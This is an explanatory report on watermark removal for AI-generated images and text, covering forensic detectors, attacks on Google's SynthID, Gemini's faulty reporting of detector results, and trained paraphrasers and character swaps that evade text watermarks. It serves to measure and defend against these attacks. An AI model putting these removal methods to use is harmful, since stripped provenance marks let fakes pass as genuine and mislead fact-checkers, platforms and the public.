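None of the six removers is designed to hide its traces, so an attacker who knows about the forensic detector poses a harder test. Goonatilake and Ateniese used full access to the forensic detector to alter 6,000 CtrlRegen+ outputs and lower the scores it gave them, changing no pixel by more than eight brightness levels out of 255. The altered images evaded the forensic detector 99.97% of the time, again at a score threshold of 0.5.

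They then trained a new detector on some of the tuned images and tested it on 900 other tuned images and 905 clean ones. It separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The tuning had allowed the images to evade one detector but had not made them resemble clean images.

In each of three more rounds, they tuned the original CtrlRegen+ outputs against the newest detector, then trained another. With the same full access to the newest detector, they now evaded it only 0.35%, 0.63% and 1.38% of the time. Because they were trained on tuned images, the new detectors evidently lacked the weakness that had made the first one so easy to evade.

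The 99.97% is therefore a designed rate that assumes the defender never updates. If the defender does update, almost everything still gets through until they have obtained enough tuned images to learn from, and then the rate falls close to zero. The experiment also covered only one remover, and nobody ran the watermark detector on the tuned images, so none of them counts as a joint success.

Other attempts at stealth did little better. Goonatilake and Ateniese tried several, including a general diffusion-based editor and a method that moved an image's statistics closer to those of clean images. They judged each attempt by the best of four detectors. The diffusion-based editor was the hardest to detect, but the best detector still reached an AUROC of 0.937 against it, and about a third of its images exceeded the quality budget.

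### Can removal leave no trace?

An attacker can avoid suspicion more simply if an ordinary edit removes the watermark. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, found that one crop and resize reliably erases the PRC watermark and leaves the picture looking intact. The watermark is a long string of bits, and the edit flips about half of them. Flipping each bit with a probability of one half turns any string into a random one, so a detector can no longer tell it from the string in an unmarked image. Francati and colleagues also proved that no code of this kind can survive independent changes to more than half its bits. Gunn, Zhao and Song had tested ten types of attack and found that none removed the mark without significantly degrading the image, but UnMarker and the crop have superseded that result.

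Something similar happens with a deployed watermark. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, report a Reuters test of the detection tool that Meta previewed with its Muse Image generator. The tool verified all 40 original images, but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. Such cropping also removes much of the picture, so whether the result meets the quality condition depends on which part the attacker needs.

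A forensic detector might well recognise that somebody has resized an image. But people resize innocent images all the time, so the trace would not prove an attack.

When no ordinary edit will do the job, the remover has to imitate clean images in some other way. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that this is possible in principle, using an idealised model. They divide an image into content s, which the attacker must keep, and detail c, which can change without exceeding the quality budget. Among clean images, content follows a probability distribution P(s), and detail follows a distribution R(c | s) that depends on the content. A watermark with key k changes only the detail:

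clean images: P(s) × R(c | s)

watermarked images: P(s) × Mₖ(c | s)

Suppose a remover keeps s and replaces c with new detail that stays within the budget and, across all watermarked images, follows R(c | s) exactly. Its outputs then have the same distribution as clean images, P(s) × R(c | s), so no detector can distinguish the two, even with unlimited computing power and the watermark key. Each detector would flag the outputs at its FPR. With an FPR of 1% for the forensic detector and one in a million for the watermark detector, the joint success rate would be about 99%.

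In the simplest case, the watermark sits in a block of bits that are random in clean images and don't affect how the picture looks. The remover replaces them with new random bits, which erases the mark without leaving a trace. Real images have no such block. A practical remover would have to work out which content to keep, learn what clean detail looks like for that content, and generate it within a tight budget without knowing the key. Goonatilake and Ateniese don't know how to do this for any of the systems they tested. It looks especially hard for a watermark like Tree-Ring, which affects the layout of the whole picture and so isn't confined to replaceable detail. Still, the proof means that a defender can't assume every future remover will leave traces.

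### A harder test for the forensic detector

Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, had the same idea independently at about the same time. They took 5,000 photographs, marked each with Videoseal and TrustMark, and applied four removers. They trained a single forensic detector for all four removers, rather than one for each, because a platform won't know which remover an attacker has used.

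The results are much less favourable to the defender. The TPR ranged from 67.5% to 99.8% at an FPR of 1%, and from 25.3% to 81.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. The remover DiffPure, which adds a little noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, was the hardest to detect. When Evennou and Kijak left a remover out of the training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 on familiar removers to 0.902 on the missing one, and for DiffPure it was 0.767.

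Their own figures for TrustMark don't support their conclusion that no current remover manages removal, quality and stealth together, and that the stealthier ones are less reliable at removing the mark. DiffPure removed 98.1% of the TrustMark watermarks, the best result of the four removers. At an FPR of 0.1%, the forensic detector missed 74.7% of DiffPure's outputs. If both rates describe the same images, at least 72.8% of them lost the watermark and evaded the detector (98.1 + 74.7 − 100), far more than one in 750. Even at an FPR of 1%, the figure is at least 30.6%. The images also looked good, with an average LPIPS of 0.068, far below the 0.35 that Goonatilake and Ateniese allowed.

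Using a single detector can't be the whole explanation. Goonatilake and Ateniese also trained one detector on all six of their removers together, and it had a TPR of 97.6% at an FPR of 1% and 82.4% at 0.1%. The two studies differ in their removers, watermarks, image sizes and amounts of training data, and neither isolates which difference matters. The comparison does show that removal isn't always detected near-perfectly.

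Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RemTraceNet*, tested how well a defender can do with few examples. They trained a separate detector for each of 23 ways of processing an image, using only 100 processed images for each. Averaged over the 23 processes and ten watermarks, the TPR was 83% to 88% at an FPR of 1%, depending on the image size and whether the innocent images had watermarks. Five of the ten watermarks were absent from the training data. A defender who learns of a new remover could therefore build a fairly good detector after collecting or making a hundred examples. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose each threshold after seeing the test scores and used only 100 innocent images to define an FPR of 1%. Twelve of the 23 processes were conventional distortions, such as signal and geometric changes, which innocent users also make.

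By contrast, *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), a study of diffusion-based removal, reports no obvious consistent artefacts in its attacked images and calls detecting removal an open problem. This is only slight evidence that removal left no traces, because looking for obvious artefacts is a much weaker test than training a classifier on thousands of examples.

### When images reach a platform

Images lose detail on their way to a platform, which can also remove forensic traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese measured how well an earlier version of their UnMarker detector worked on images after JPEG compression, which discards more detail at lower quality settings.

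| JPEG quality | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| No recompression | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| 90 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 74.5% | 28.2% |

UnMarker had removed all 150 watermarks and left all 150 images intact, so its joint success rate depended only on the forensic detector. If its images were compressed at quality 75, about a quarter would evade that detector at an FPR of 1%, raising the joint success rate from zero to roughly 25%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the rate would be over 70%. These estimates assume that compression wouldn't push the images over the quality budget or make the watermark readable again, and nobody has run the joint test.

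A heavier test imitated social media by compressing images, shrinking them and compressing them again. The UnMarker detector's AUROC fell to 0.766, while the other five detectors stayed at 0.995 or higher. This exception matters because UnMarker was by far the best remover by the usual two conditions. Goonatilake and Ateniese think it would help a defender to train on images compressed in the same way, but they haven't tested this.

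An FPR of 1% is also too high for routine screening if watermark removal is rare, as with hidden messages. Evennou and Kijak calculate that even at 0.1%, a platform handling a million images a day would flag about 1,000 clean ones daily. They suggest using a forensic detector to watch a few prominent accounts or to choose images for a second check. Yang and colleagues add that a flag can't establish who owns an image or what the person who processed it intended.

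Many platforms may not look for traces at all. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content commit to providing a way to detect it, but according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, they "may include" a forensic detector rather than having to. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that forensic detection of content stripped of its marking remains optional because the code describes the technology as too immature to meet the legal quality requirements.

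If a platform checks only for the watermark, every image meets the third condition automatically, and UnMarker's joint success in the 750-image study would have been 150 out of 150. The same applies to an attacker who only wants to avoid an automatic "AI-generated" label and doesn't care what a later investigation finds. An attacker who expects a journalist or a court to examine the picture faces conditions closer to the laboratory test, particularly if the investigator can obtain an uncompressed copy and has examples of output from the remover the attacker used.

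## Do removal rates hold against a watermark in public use?

Most of the rates so far come from watermarks that researchers ran on their own computers. SynthID, the watermark that Google puts on its AI-generated images, is in public use and had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Outsiders can attack genuine SynthID images and check the results on Google's detector, although they can't see its scores or its threshold. Ordinary edits rarely defeat the watermark. Deliberate attacks have defeated it much more often, with reported evasion rates of about 79% and 100%, but the 100% comes from a test of 20 images that relied on a chatbot to report the detector's results, which it sometimes did wrongly.

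### Google's own benchmark

Gowal and colleagues, who built the system at Google DeepMind, expect that people who remove or forge watermarks may also try to steal the detector, extract secret keys or tamper with the hidden message. They worry particularly about attackers who have pairs of the same image with and without its watermark, because subtracting one from the other leaves the watermark. Google can keep pairs, keys and unlimited queries to itself while it runs the system internally, but it loses some of that control when it licenses the encoder to other companies.

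Google's goal is to make black-box attacks too expensive to run at scale. An attacker who can remove the watermark from a hundred thousand pictures a day defeats that goal, but one who spends an hour removing it from a single picture does not.

The published benchmark measures how well SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, can be detected after common edits, rather than after deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 edits, such as crops, rotations, filters, compression, added text and combinations of these. They ran each edit once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting, with the detection threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%.

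| Edits | TPR, SynthID-O | Evasion rate, SynthID-O | Evasion rate, WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 99.98% | 0.02% | 9.38% |
| All 30, most severe | 99.72% | 0.28% | 16.63% |
| Combinations only, most severe | 98.06% | 1.94% | 44.04% |

WAM, the research watermark that general-purpose attacks easily removed in an earlier test, was the next best overall, but far behind SynthID-O. People who rated the images also found fewer visible artefacts from SynthID-O than from any rival.

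The "worst-case" figure of 99.72% is an average over 30 edits at full strength, so it doesn't describe the most damaging edit for each picture. Full strength isn't always the most damaging setting either. Gowal and colleagues themselves criticise other benchmarks for using fixed strengths, since a neural network can cope with a 90-degree rotation and fail on a small one.

More importantly, the benchmark doesn't include any attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues say they tested SynthID against removal attacks during development, including weak regeneration attacks that pass the image through an autoencoder, but they don't report evasion rates for these attacks in their main results. The benchmark also uses photographs, which they chose because realistic pictures are the most likely source of misinformation. Google's generators also produce pixel art, sparse drawings and logos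 in a few flat colours, and Gowal and colleagues warn that a watermark can be fragile on such images. The evasion rate for those may well be higher than 0.28%, even without an attacker.

Evidence from outside Google is consistent with the benchmark's results on ordinary edits. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reaches the same verdict, and a French report, *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, describes the watermark as particularly resistant to modification and compression. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that in July 2026 SynthID exposed a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared it on several platforms. This is only one image, and its maker may never have tried to remove the watermark.

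### UnMarker

UnMarker, the remover that adjusts pixels directly, is much more effective than an ordinary edit. According to the United Nations University, it cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to around 21%, an evasion rate of about 79%. The detector recognised every image before the attack, so the misses afterwards are due to UnMarker. The attacker needs a powerful graphics processor, but no access to the detector or knowledge of the watermark.

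*Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, from the University of Waterloo, where UnMarker was developed, gives a vaguer figure. It puts the success rate at more than 50% across different AI models, including Google's. The two statements are compatible but support different conclusions about SynthID. The precision of the 21% figure also depends on how many images were tested. Four detections in 20 images and 210 in 1,000 both come to about 21%, but the second would be far stronger evidence.

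### A claim to have found the pattern

In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny published code and claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID. TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* reports that the developer used 200 images from Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and some signal processing. Google says the claim is untrue.

The idea resembles an attack that uses pairs of watermarked and original images. Somebody who asks a generator for a completely black picture knows the original in advance, because every pixel should be zero. Any pixel that isn't zero might belong to the watermark. Averaging many such pictures suppresses what varies between them and leaves what they share.

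The patterns that black pictures share may not all come from the watermark, because the generator and the file format can also leave faint, regular patterns. A pattern learned from black pictures may also be of little use on a photograph of a street, because Gowal and colleagues trained their encoder to make each mark depend on the content of its image. They did this to stop people from copying a mark from one picture to another, but it should also make it harder to subtract a mark learned elsewhere. They also mention that an operator can leave nearly uniform images unmarked, though the paper doesn't say that Google does.

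The main problem is the choice of detector. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, objected that the developer's tool tests its removal against its own detector and not the one in Gemini. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, the tool's results show only how much of a suspected pattern is left after the attempted removal. Google's decoder is a neural network that may rely on entirely different features. Attacks on stand-in detectors often fail to transfer, as the tests with HiDDeN surrogates showed, so a large drop in the developer's own signal measure can't be read as an evasion rate. Google denies the claim but has an obvious interest in doing so. Running a decent number of cleaned images through Google's detector would settle the matter.

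### Twenty images and nine attacks

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MarkNull*, used Google's detector to test nine removal attacks, two of them their own, on 20 images made with Imagen 3, one of Google's generators. To score the results, they followed the procedure in Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, uploading each image to Gemini in fast mode and asking about it.

MarkNull, the main attack, works with no access to the target. It uses a public diffusion model to convert the picture into that model's compressed form and estimate the starting noise that could have produced it. It then adjusts the compressed form until the two no longer line up, while keeping the picture close to the original. MarkNull-A is a neural network trained to do much the same in one step.

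| Attack | Evasion rate | Quality score (0 to 5) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0% | 4.07 | up to 1 |
| MarkNull | 100% | 3.87 | 5 to 10 |
| MarkNull-A | 100% | 3.70 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 100% | 3.66 | up to 1 |
| NoisePrints attack | 100% | 3.45 | 10 to 50 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 100% | 3.29 | 5 to 10 |
| Imprint | 100% | 3.21 | 10 to 50 |
| UnMarker | 100% | 2.86 | over 700 |
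| NFPA | 100% | 1.21 | 1 to 5 |

The only attack that failed against SynthID was rebuilding the image with an autoencoder, the sort of weak attack that Gowal and colleagues say they prepared for. Rebuilding it with a diffusion model, a stronger version of the same idea, worked every time. The diffusion attack has been public since 2024, so an attacker could have removed SynthID without MarkNull, whose main advantage is that it preserves the picture a little better.

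These results are directly relevant to Google's goal. One graphics processor could run MarkNull-A on about 170,000 images a day, at 0.5 seconds per image, compared with about 120 for UnMarker, which takes over 700 seconds per image. If the evasion rates are roughly right, cost is no longer much of a barrier for anyone who can rent a suitable processor.

However, the success rule is generous because it counts any attack after which Gemini reports no watermark, whatever the picture looks like. NFPA therefore gets 100% despite having by far the worst quality score. That score can't replace a minimum quality requirement, because it adds up five measures that Cao and colleagues rescaled between the best and worst results among the attacks they compared. It ranks the attacks but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for a particular purpose.

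They do give absolute figures for a milder version of MarkNull, which they say also reached 100%. Its LPIPS was 0.12, well below the 0.35 limit in the 750-image study, but its PSNR was only 25.4 dB, a typical change of about 14 brightness levels out of 255. Blind attackers likewise had to go to 30 dB or lower against Videoseal and TrustMark. This much change is probably acceptable to an attacker who only wants the picture to look right, but not to one who needs the pixels to stay close to the original, and none of these results shows that the second kind of attacker would succeed.

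The sample of 20 images is also small, so a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%. But chance doesn't easily explain why UnMarker scored 100% here and about 79% earlier, because a true rate of 79% would produce 20 successes in a row less than 1% of the time. Something else probably differed, such as the images, the version of SynthID or the way the researchers read the detector. UnMarker's perfect score is also a little odd because, in the same paper, it left most of the hidden message readable on seven of eight research watermarks.

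### The chatbot as a measuring instrument

Gemini is a language model that calls the detector and reports the result to the user, and it can misreport that result.

The Intercept (2026) got conflicting answers in January when it used Gemini to check an image that the White House had posted on X. The first answer was that the image carried markers of Google's AI tools. The third answer, for the same image, was that Google's AI had not made it.

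Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found a more specific fault in July. Schenk, a co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, opened four chats and uploaded two files to each, one genuine and one made with Gemini, in varying order. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file when Schenk asked about the second, although a graphic after every question indicated that it was contacting the verification tool. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files, including an image followed by a video. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had rolled out a fix, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm this.

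A fault like this can ruin an evasion test without leaving any sign. Suppose an attack works on 80% of images, and a researcher checks 20 of them one after another in a single chat. Gemini would report 20 evasions if the first image evades the detector and none if it doesn't. The sample would effectively be one image, so the published rate would be 100% four times out of five and 0% the rest of the time.

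All nine rates that Cao and colleagues report are either 0% or 100%. Their paper appeared in August, so they probably ran the test before the fix, and their description doesn't mention starting a new chat for each image. This is far from proof that the fault affected their results, because eight strong attacks and one weak one would produce the same table, the researchers may well have used separate chats, and Schenk's tests don't establish when the fault began. Still, the 100% warrants less confidence than 20 separate readings normally would.

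Cao and colleagues do not report two simple controls that would have helped: Gemini's results for the same images before the attacks, and its results for images that never had a watermark. The autoencoder row partly makes up for the first omission, because Gemini still reported a watermark on those images, so at least some of them had one that the detector could find. No other result makes up for the missing results on unwatermarked images.

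### After the detector opened to everyone

Until the autumn of 2026, most people could check an image for Google's watermark only through Gemini or another Google product, because the separate detector website was limited to journalists, researchers and other testers. On 6 October, Google opened the website to anyone who signs in. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the website recognises marked media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The website has daily limits, and its terms forbid automated bulk checking.

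The wider coverage closes one gap that let watermarked images evade detection without any attack. In July, as Schenk noted, Gemini recognised only content from Google's own tools, although other companies had begun to use SynthID. Gemini could therefore miss a ChatGPT picture even if its watermark was intact.

The website gives attackers a more dependable version of the check inside Gemini, which people had used 50 million times by May. It answers either "detected" or "not detected", the same kind of information that the black-box attacker had in the comparison of Broken-Arrows with newer watermarks. That attacker needed up to 2,000 answers per image. If the daily limit were 50 checks, for example, getting 2,000 answers would take 40 days with one account. An attacker could go faster by opening many accounts or automating the process, but that would break the rules and risk discovery. Google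 also keeps a signature of each upload for 24 hours, which it could use to notice a long series of nearly identical pictures.

The limits do much less to stop an attacker who only wants to know whether a removal has worked, because that takes one check per attempt. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

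1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, but without the detector the attacker wouldn't know which of the ten versions to publish. For most attacks 89% is too high, because a watermark that survives one attempt on a picture is likely to survive the next. Even so, a few checks with the detector make a mediocre attack fairly good for somebody who cares about a single image. They help much less with a hundred thousand images, and in this respect the daily limits fit Google's stated goal quite well.

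The website gives only two answers, which also helps the attacker slightly. Gowal and colleagues describe a system that could abstain when the evidence is unclear, but the website reports "not detected" whenever the detector finds no confident signal. An attacker therefore only has to make the evidence unclear, rather than make the picture look unmarked. Google warns users that a negative result doesn't rule out AI, but many people will assume it does.

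### Real photographs that the detector flagged

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported on 21 October that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

It is hard to be certain that all five were false positives. Somebody in a politician's office may have used an AI tool to brighten a photograph or tidy its background, in which case the watermark would be real even though the photograph showed a real scene. But Google changed the detector, which suggests that it found something to correct. Google also acknowledges in its guidance that the detector can, in very rare cases, flag content that never had a watermark.

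Five cases don't give a false positive rate, because Full Fact was looking for errors and the number of innocent images people had checked is unknown. Google counts about a million verification requests a day across its products, which could mean between one false alarm a day, at a false positive rate of one in a million, and about 1,000, at the benchmark's 0.1%. Five wrong labels over a week or two would be unsurprising at either rate. According to Rijo, the material Google published with the website gives no accuracy rates.

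Gowal and colleagues explain how a detector can be set to a chosen FPR, and their method also suggests how real photographs might slip through. They collect n images that are known to be unmarked and compute the detector's score for each. A new image then gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of the n unmarked images that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If the detector flags images only when p is at or below 0.001, it will wrongly flag at most one unmarked image in 1,000 on average. With n unmarked images in the collection, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a threshold of one in a million requires at least 999,999 of them. The guarantee also applies only to images like those in the collection. If a certain phone or website processes photographs in a way that the collection doesn't represent, the FPR on those photographs can be much higher, as happens with cover-source mismatch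 in steganalysis. Adding those photographs to the collection is one way to fix this without retraining the network.

Any such correction can change the evasion rate as well. If Google made the detector stricter about what it flags, some attacked images it used to catch will now get through. If Google retrained the network, the rate could move in either direction. The results for UnMarker and MarkNull come from before the October update, so they may no longer hold exactly.

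### Why the tests can't supply a rate for real evaders

In outside tests, SynthID survives nearly all ordinary editing. Limited evidence suggests that it often fails when attackers rebuild the image with a diffusion model, even if they know nothing about the detector. The difference is too large for a small sample or a few misreported results to fully explain, although a systematic fault in the chatbot could have exaggerated it.

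The share of real removal attempts that succeed is hard to measure. The detector gives the same negative result whether a picture never had a SynthID mark, lost it through ordinary handling, or had it removed on purpose. Successful evasions therefore can't be told apart from innocent pictures, while failures such as the McConnell hoax make the news, so counting the known cases would make SynthID look almost unbeatable.

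It is also unclear who should be counted when measuring evasion in public use. A person who wants an unmarked fake can use a generator that doesn't add SynthID. Those who attack the watermark presumably prefer a particular company's model, or already have a marked picture they want to pass off as something else. They may be more skilled than the average user, or they may just run the first free tool they find. The evasion rate would be very different for skilled attackers and for people who run a free tool, and no laboratory test can determine how many there are of each.

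Google is better placed than outsiders to measure how often watermarks are removed in public use. Gowal and colleagues explored a second method of tracing images, in which the company stores a compact numerical fingerprint of each picture it generates and later searches for close matches. If an uploaded picture matched a stored fingerprint but had no detectable watermark, Google would know that the picture had lost its watermark. It would still have to distinguish deliberate removal from heavy editing, perhaps with a forensic detector of the kind that caught nearly all of UnMarker's outputs, and allow for false matches, which become more common as the database grows. Although people who upload pictures to a detector aren't a random sample of those who share them, the count would be based on pictures that real people had altered for their own reasons.

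## What changes the evasion rate of text watermarks?

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so a thorough enough rewrite always removes it. The evasion rate depends on how much an attacker can rewrite without losing the meaning. Published rates range from under 20% for light word swaps to over 96% for a language model trained to remove watermarks. Google watermarks Gemini text with SynthID-Text, and future Claude models will use a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI extended its own marking to text in the European Union in October 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

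### How words carry a watermark

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. For example, either "overcast" or "grey" could follow "The weather today was cold and". A watermarked model replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the previous few tokens. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the text matches them more often than it would by chance.

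KGW, an early scheme that many studies use for comparison, shows this most simply. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose a green token. SynthID-Text instead draws several candidate tokens and uses the key to run a tournament between them. Both detectors add up small pieces of evidence over the whole passage. For green lists, the total is

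z = (H − γn) ÷ √(nγ(1 − γ))

where n is the number of tokens, H is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. In unmarked text, z is close to zero on average and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time.

*Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) includes a watermarked paragraph about *Don Quixote* and two rewrites of it, with counts of the green and red tokens. The z scores below assume that half the vocabulary is green.

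| Version | Green | Red | Share green | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked original | 163 | 36 | 82% | 9.0 |
| Rewrite by an ordinary language model | 125 | 69 | 64% | 4.0 |
| Rewrite by a model trained to remove watermarks | 81 | 78 | 51% | 0.2 |

The ordinary rewrite removed more than half of the surplus green tokens, but a detector with an FPR of 1%, which flags passages with z above 2.33, would still catch it. For a given share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the passage's length, so a rewrite a quarter as long would have had a z of 2.0 and evaded detection. To get below 2.33, an attacker has to reduce the green share to about 66% in a passage of 50 tokens, 58% in one of 200 and 54% in one of 800.

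A longer passage makes evasion harder only if the rewrite leaves some of the watermark's signal. The trained model's rewrite has a green share of 51%, which is what chance would produce, so length doesn't help the detector. *VOW* (2026) reports such a case, in which the true positive rate (TPR) for one watermark fell towards zero as the detector counted more tokens in texts that a language model had rewritten.

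### Predictable text

A text watermark can only be embedded where more than one word would do. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark can't influence the choice. Anthropic says that factual passages and code therefore carry less of the watermark, and that text Claude has only proofread may carry too little to detect. The detector can miss such text even without an attack. *EntroBench* (2026) also finds that ordinary changes by users who aren't trying to evade detection can substantially weaken the signal.

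Predictable text restricts the attacker too, since there are few other ways to say the same thing. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) reports that paraphrases of marked translations were often poor. Predictability can therefore raise or lower the evasion rate, depending on whether the evaluators require the altered text to keep its meaning.

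### Training a model to rewrite

Diaa, Aremu and Lukas considered attackers who know how a watermark works but have neither its key nor its detector. They can watermark text with their own keys and use it to train a small model to prefer rewrites that remove the watermark and keep the text's quality. Collecting 7,000 examples and training on them took less than seven hours on one GPU and cost under $10.

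Diaa and colleagues tested four text watermarks, counting a text as marked if its p-value was below 0.01. Models trained against the watermark they later attacked had evasion rates of at least 96.6%. Models trained against one watermark and tested on another still reached at least 94.3%. The often-quoted figure of over 96% therefore applies to attackers who know which watermark they face, though guessing wrong lowered the rate only slightly. Image attacks transferred much less well, with surrogates for HiDDeN never exceeding 21.1% against other methods. Diaa and colleagues suggest that text attacks transfer because all four watermarks work on tokens, so a rewrite that changes the right number of tokens defeats any of them.

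Those rates are for text from a model with 13 billion parameters. Against a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters and a watermark called Exp, the choice of attack mattered a great deal:

| Attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Swapping words, synonyms or contractions | under 20% |
| Rewriting with Llama 2 7B, untrained for the task | 61.8% |
| Rewriting with GPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B trained against a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
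| Qwen2.5 7B trained against Exp | 97.3% |

Exp would have looked robust in an evaluation that tried only word swaps. But most of the quality scores in this study came from another language model, and Diaa and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not match human judgement.

The gap between ordinary and trained models can be even wider on long texts. In *RLCracker*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked Unigram, a watermark that uses one green list for the whole text. An attacker has to change many more words in Unigram than in KGW, because changing a word in KGW also changes the green lists for the words after it, while in Unigram it affects only that word. GPT-4o removed the watermark from 6.75% of 1,500-token texts, while a trained model with only 3 billion parameters removed it from 98.5%.

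Extra attempts also raise the evasion rate, particularly if the attacker can check them. When Huang and colleagues let an untrained model rewrite each text 20 times, at least one version evaded detection for 89% of texts, compared with 32% for a single try. As with images, the attacker needs access to the detector to identify that version. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports results for its own watermark on 200-token texts at an FPR of 1%. The evasion rate was 68% after one rewrite, 83% after three rounds of rewriting and 97% when the attacker used the private detector to choose the best of eight candidates.

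### Changing letters instead of words

An attacker can also change single letters instead of whole words, by adding typos or substituting lookalike characters. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, presented at the security conference NDSS) explains why this works. A changed letter in the middle of a word makes the detector split the word into about three tokens, none of which the model originally chose. It also disrupts the detector's calculation for the next token. In a simple scheme, changing one letter affects about four tokens, while swapping a word affects two.

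Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who has no detector and changes letters at random places in 100-token texts. When the attacker changed 10% of the tokens, the average evasion rate against KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram was 16.7%, compared with 7.4% for word swaps. They argue that weak attacks had led researchers to believe that removing a watermark takes either a great many changes or extensive access.

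They also tested an attacker who can query the detector up to ten times per text, trains a substitute detector on the results, and uses it to choose which tokens to change. Still altering at most 10% of the tokens, this attacker evaded SynthID-Text 36% to 42% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for random changes. The attacker's average evasion rate across five watermarks was about 65%. Training the substitute took about 50,000 queries in total, and the detector had to return a score. The attack would be much harder against a service that has daily limits and answers only yes or no, like Google's website for images.

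The results support the claim that small changes can do more damage than earlier tests suggested, but not that changing letters beats rewriting in every setting. Against Unigram on text from LLaMA, two rewriting models reached evasion rates of 86.3% and 88.1%, while changing letters in half the tokens reached 82.9%. Rewriting changes more tokens, but somebody handing in an essay cares more about how it reads. Fifteen raters preferred the rewritten text, giving it an average of 2.48 out of 3, compared with 2.24 for text with changed letters and 1.26 for text with swapped words.

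A defender can clean up the text before looking for the watermark. Zhang and colleagues tried spell-checking, standardising the characters, deleting suspicious ones, and turning the text into an image and reading it back. None made much difference against attackers who had planned for it, whose average evasion rate was between 63% and 70%, compared with 66% for the original attack with no clean-up. Reading the text back from an image even helped the attackers, because it introduced errors of its own. The comparison leaves out attackers who don't expect a clean-up, and a clean-up would be most likely to catch them. For example, restoring the ordinary letters could well foil a student who uses a free tool to insert lookalikes.

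### Tests of SynthID-Text

Soon after Google published SynthID-Text, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) reported the first detailed outside test of it in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They ran the watermark on a Llama 2 model and rewrote texts of about 1,000 tokens with DIPPER, a public paraphrasing model. Over 90% of the rewrites were good paraphrases that evaded the detector at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same attack had succeeded only 2% and 26% of the time against two older green-list schemes.

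Jovanović and colleagues attribute most of this weakness to the number of preceding tokens that influence each choice. SynthID-Text uses four, so changing one word also disturbs the evidence from the words after it. The longer context also makes the watermark harder to forge. Together with other features of the design, it cut the success rate of a forgery attack from above 80% on the older schemes to 4%, although an attacker who collected three times as much marked text succeeded 15% of the time. A company more worried about false attribution than removal might reasonably accept a watermark that is easier to remove but harder to forge.

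Zhang and colleagues also used DIPPER on SynthID-Text and found a lower evasion rate, 62% to 68%, even though their texts were much shorter, which should have made evasion easier. They ran DIPPER at a fairly mild setting and chose thresholds for the best overall detection rather than a very low FPR. Either choice could outweigh the effect of length.

Some of the other rates for SynthID-Text are hard to interpret because of how the evaluators counted. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of 59 texts, or 98.3%. But the detector had detected the mark in only those 59 texts, about a fifth of the marked ones, before the attack. Of all the marked texts, about 80% went undetected before paraphrasing and 99.7% afterwards, so paraphrasing added only about 20 percentage points.

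*Vaporizer* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the detector's score falls below 0.5. Watermarked texts averaged 0.563, and unwatermarked texts averaged 0.501. If the unwatermarked scores were spread evenly around their average, about half would be above 0.5, so an attack that erased the watermark perfectly would count as successful only about half the time.

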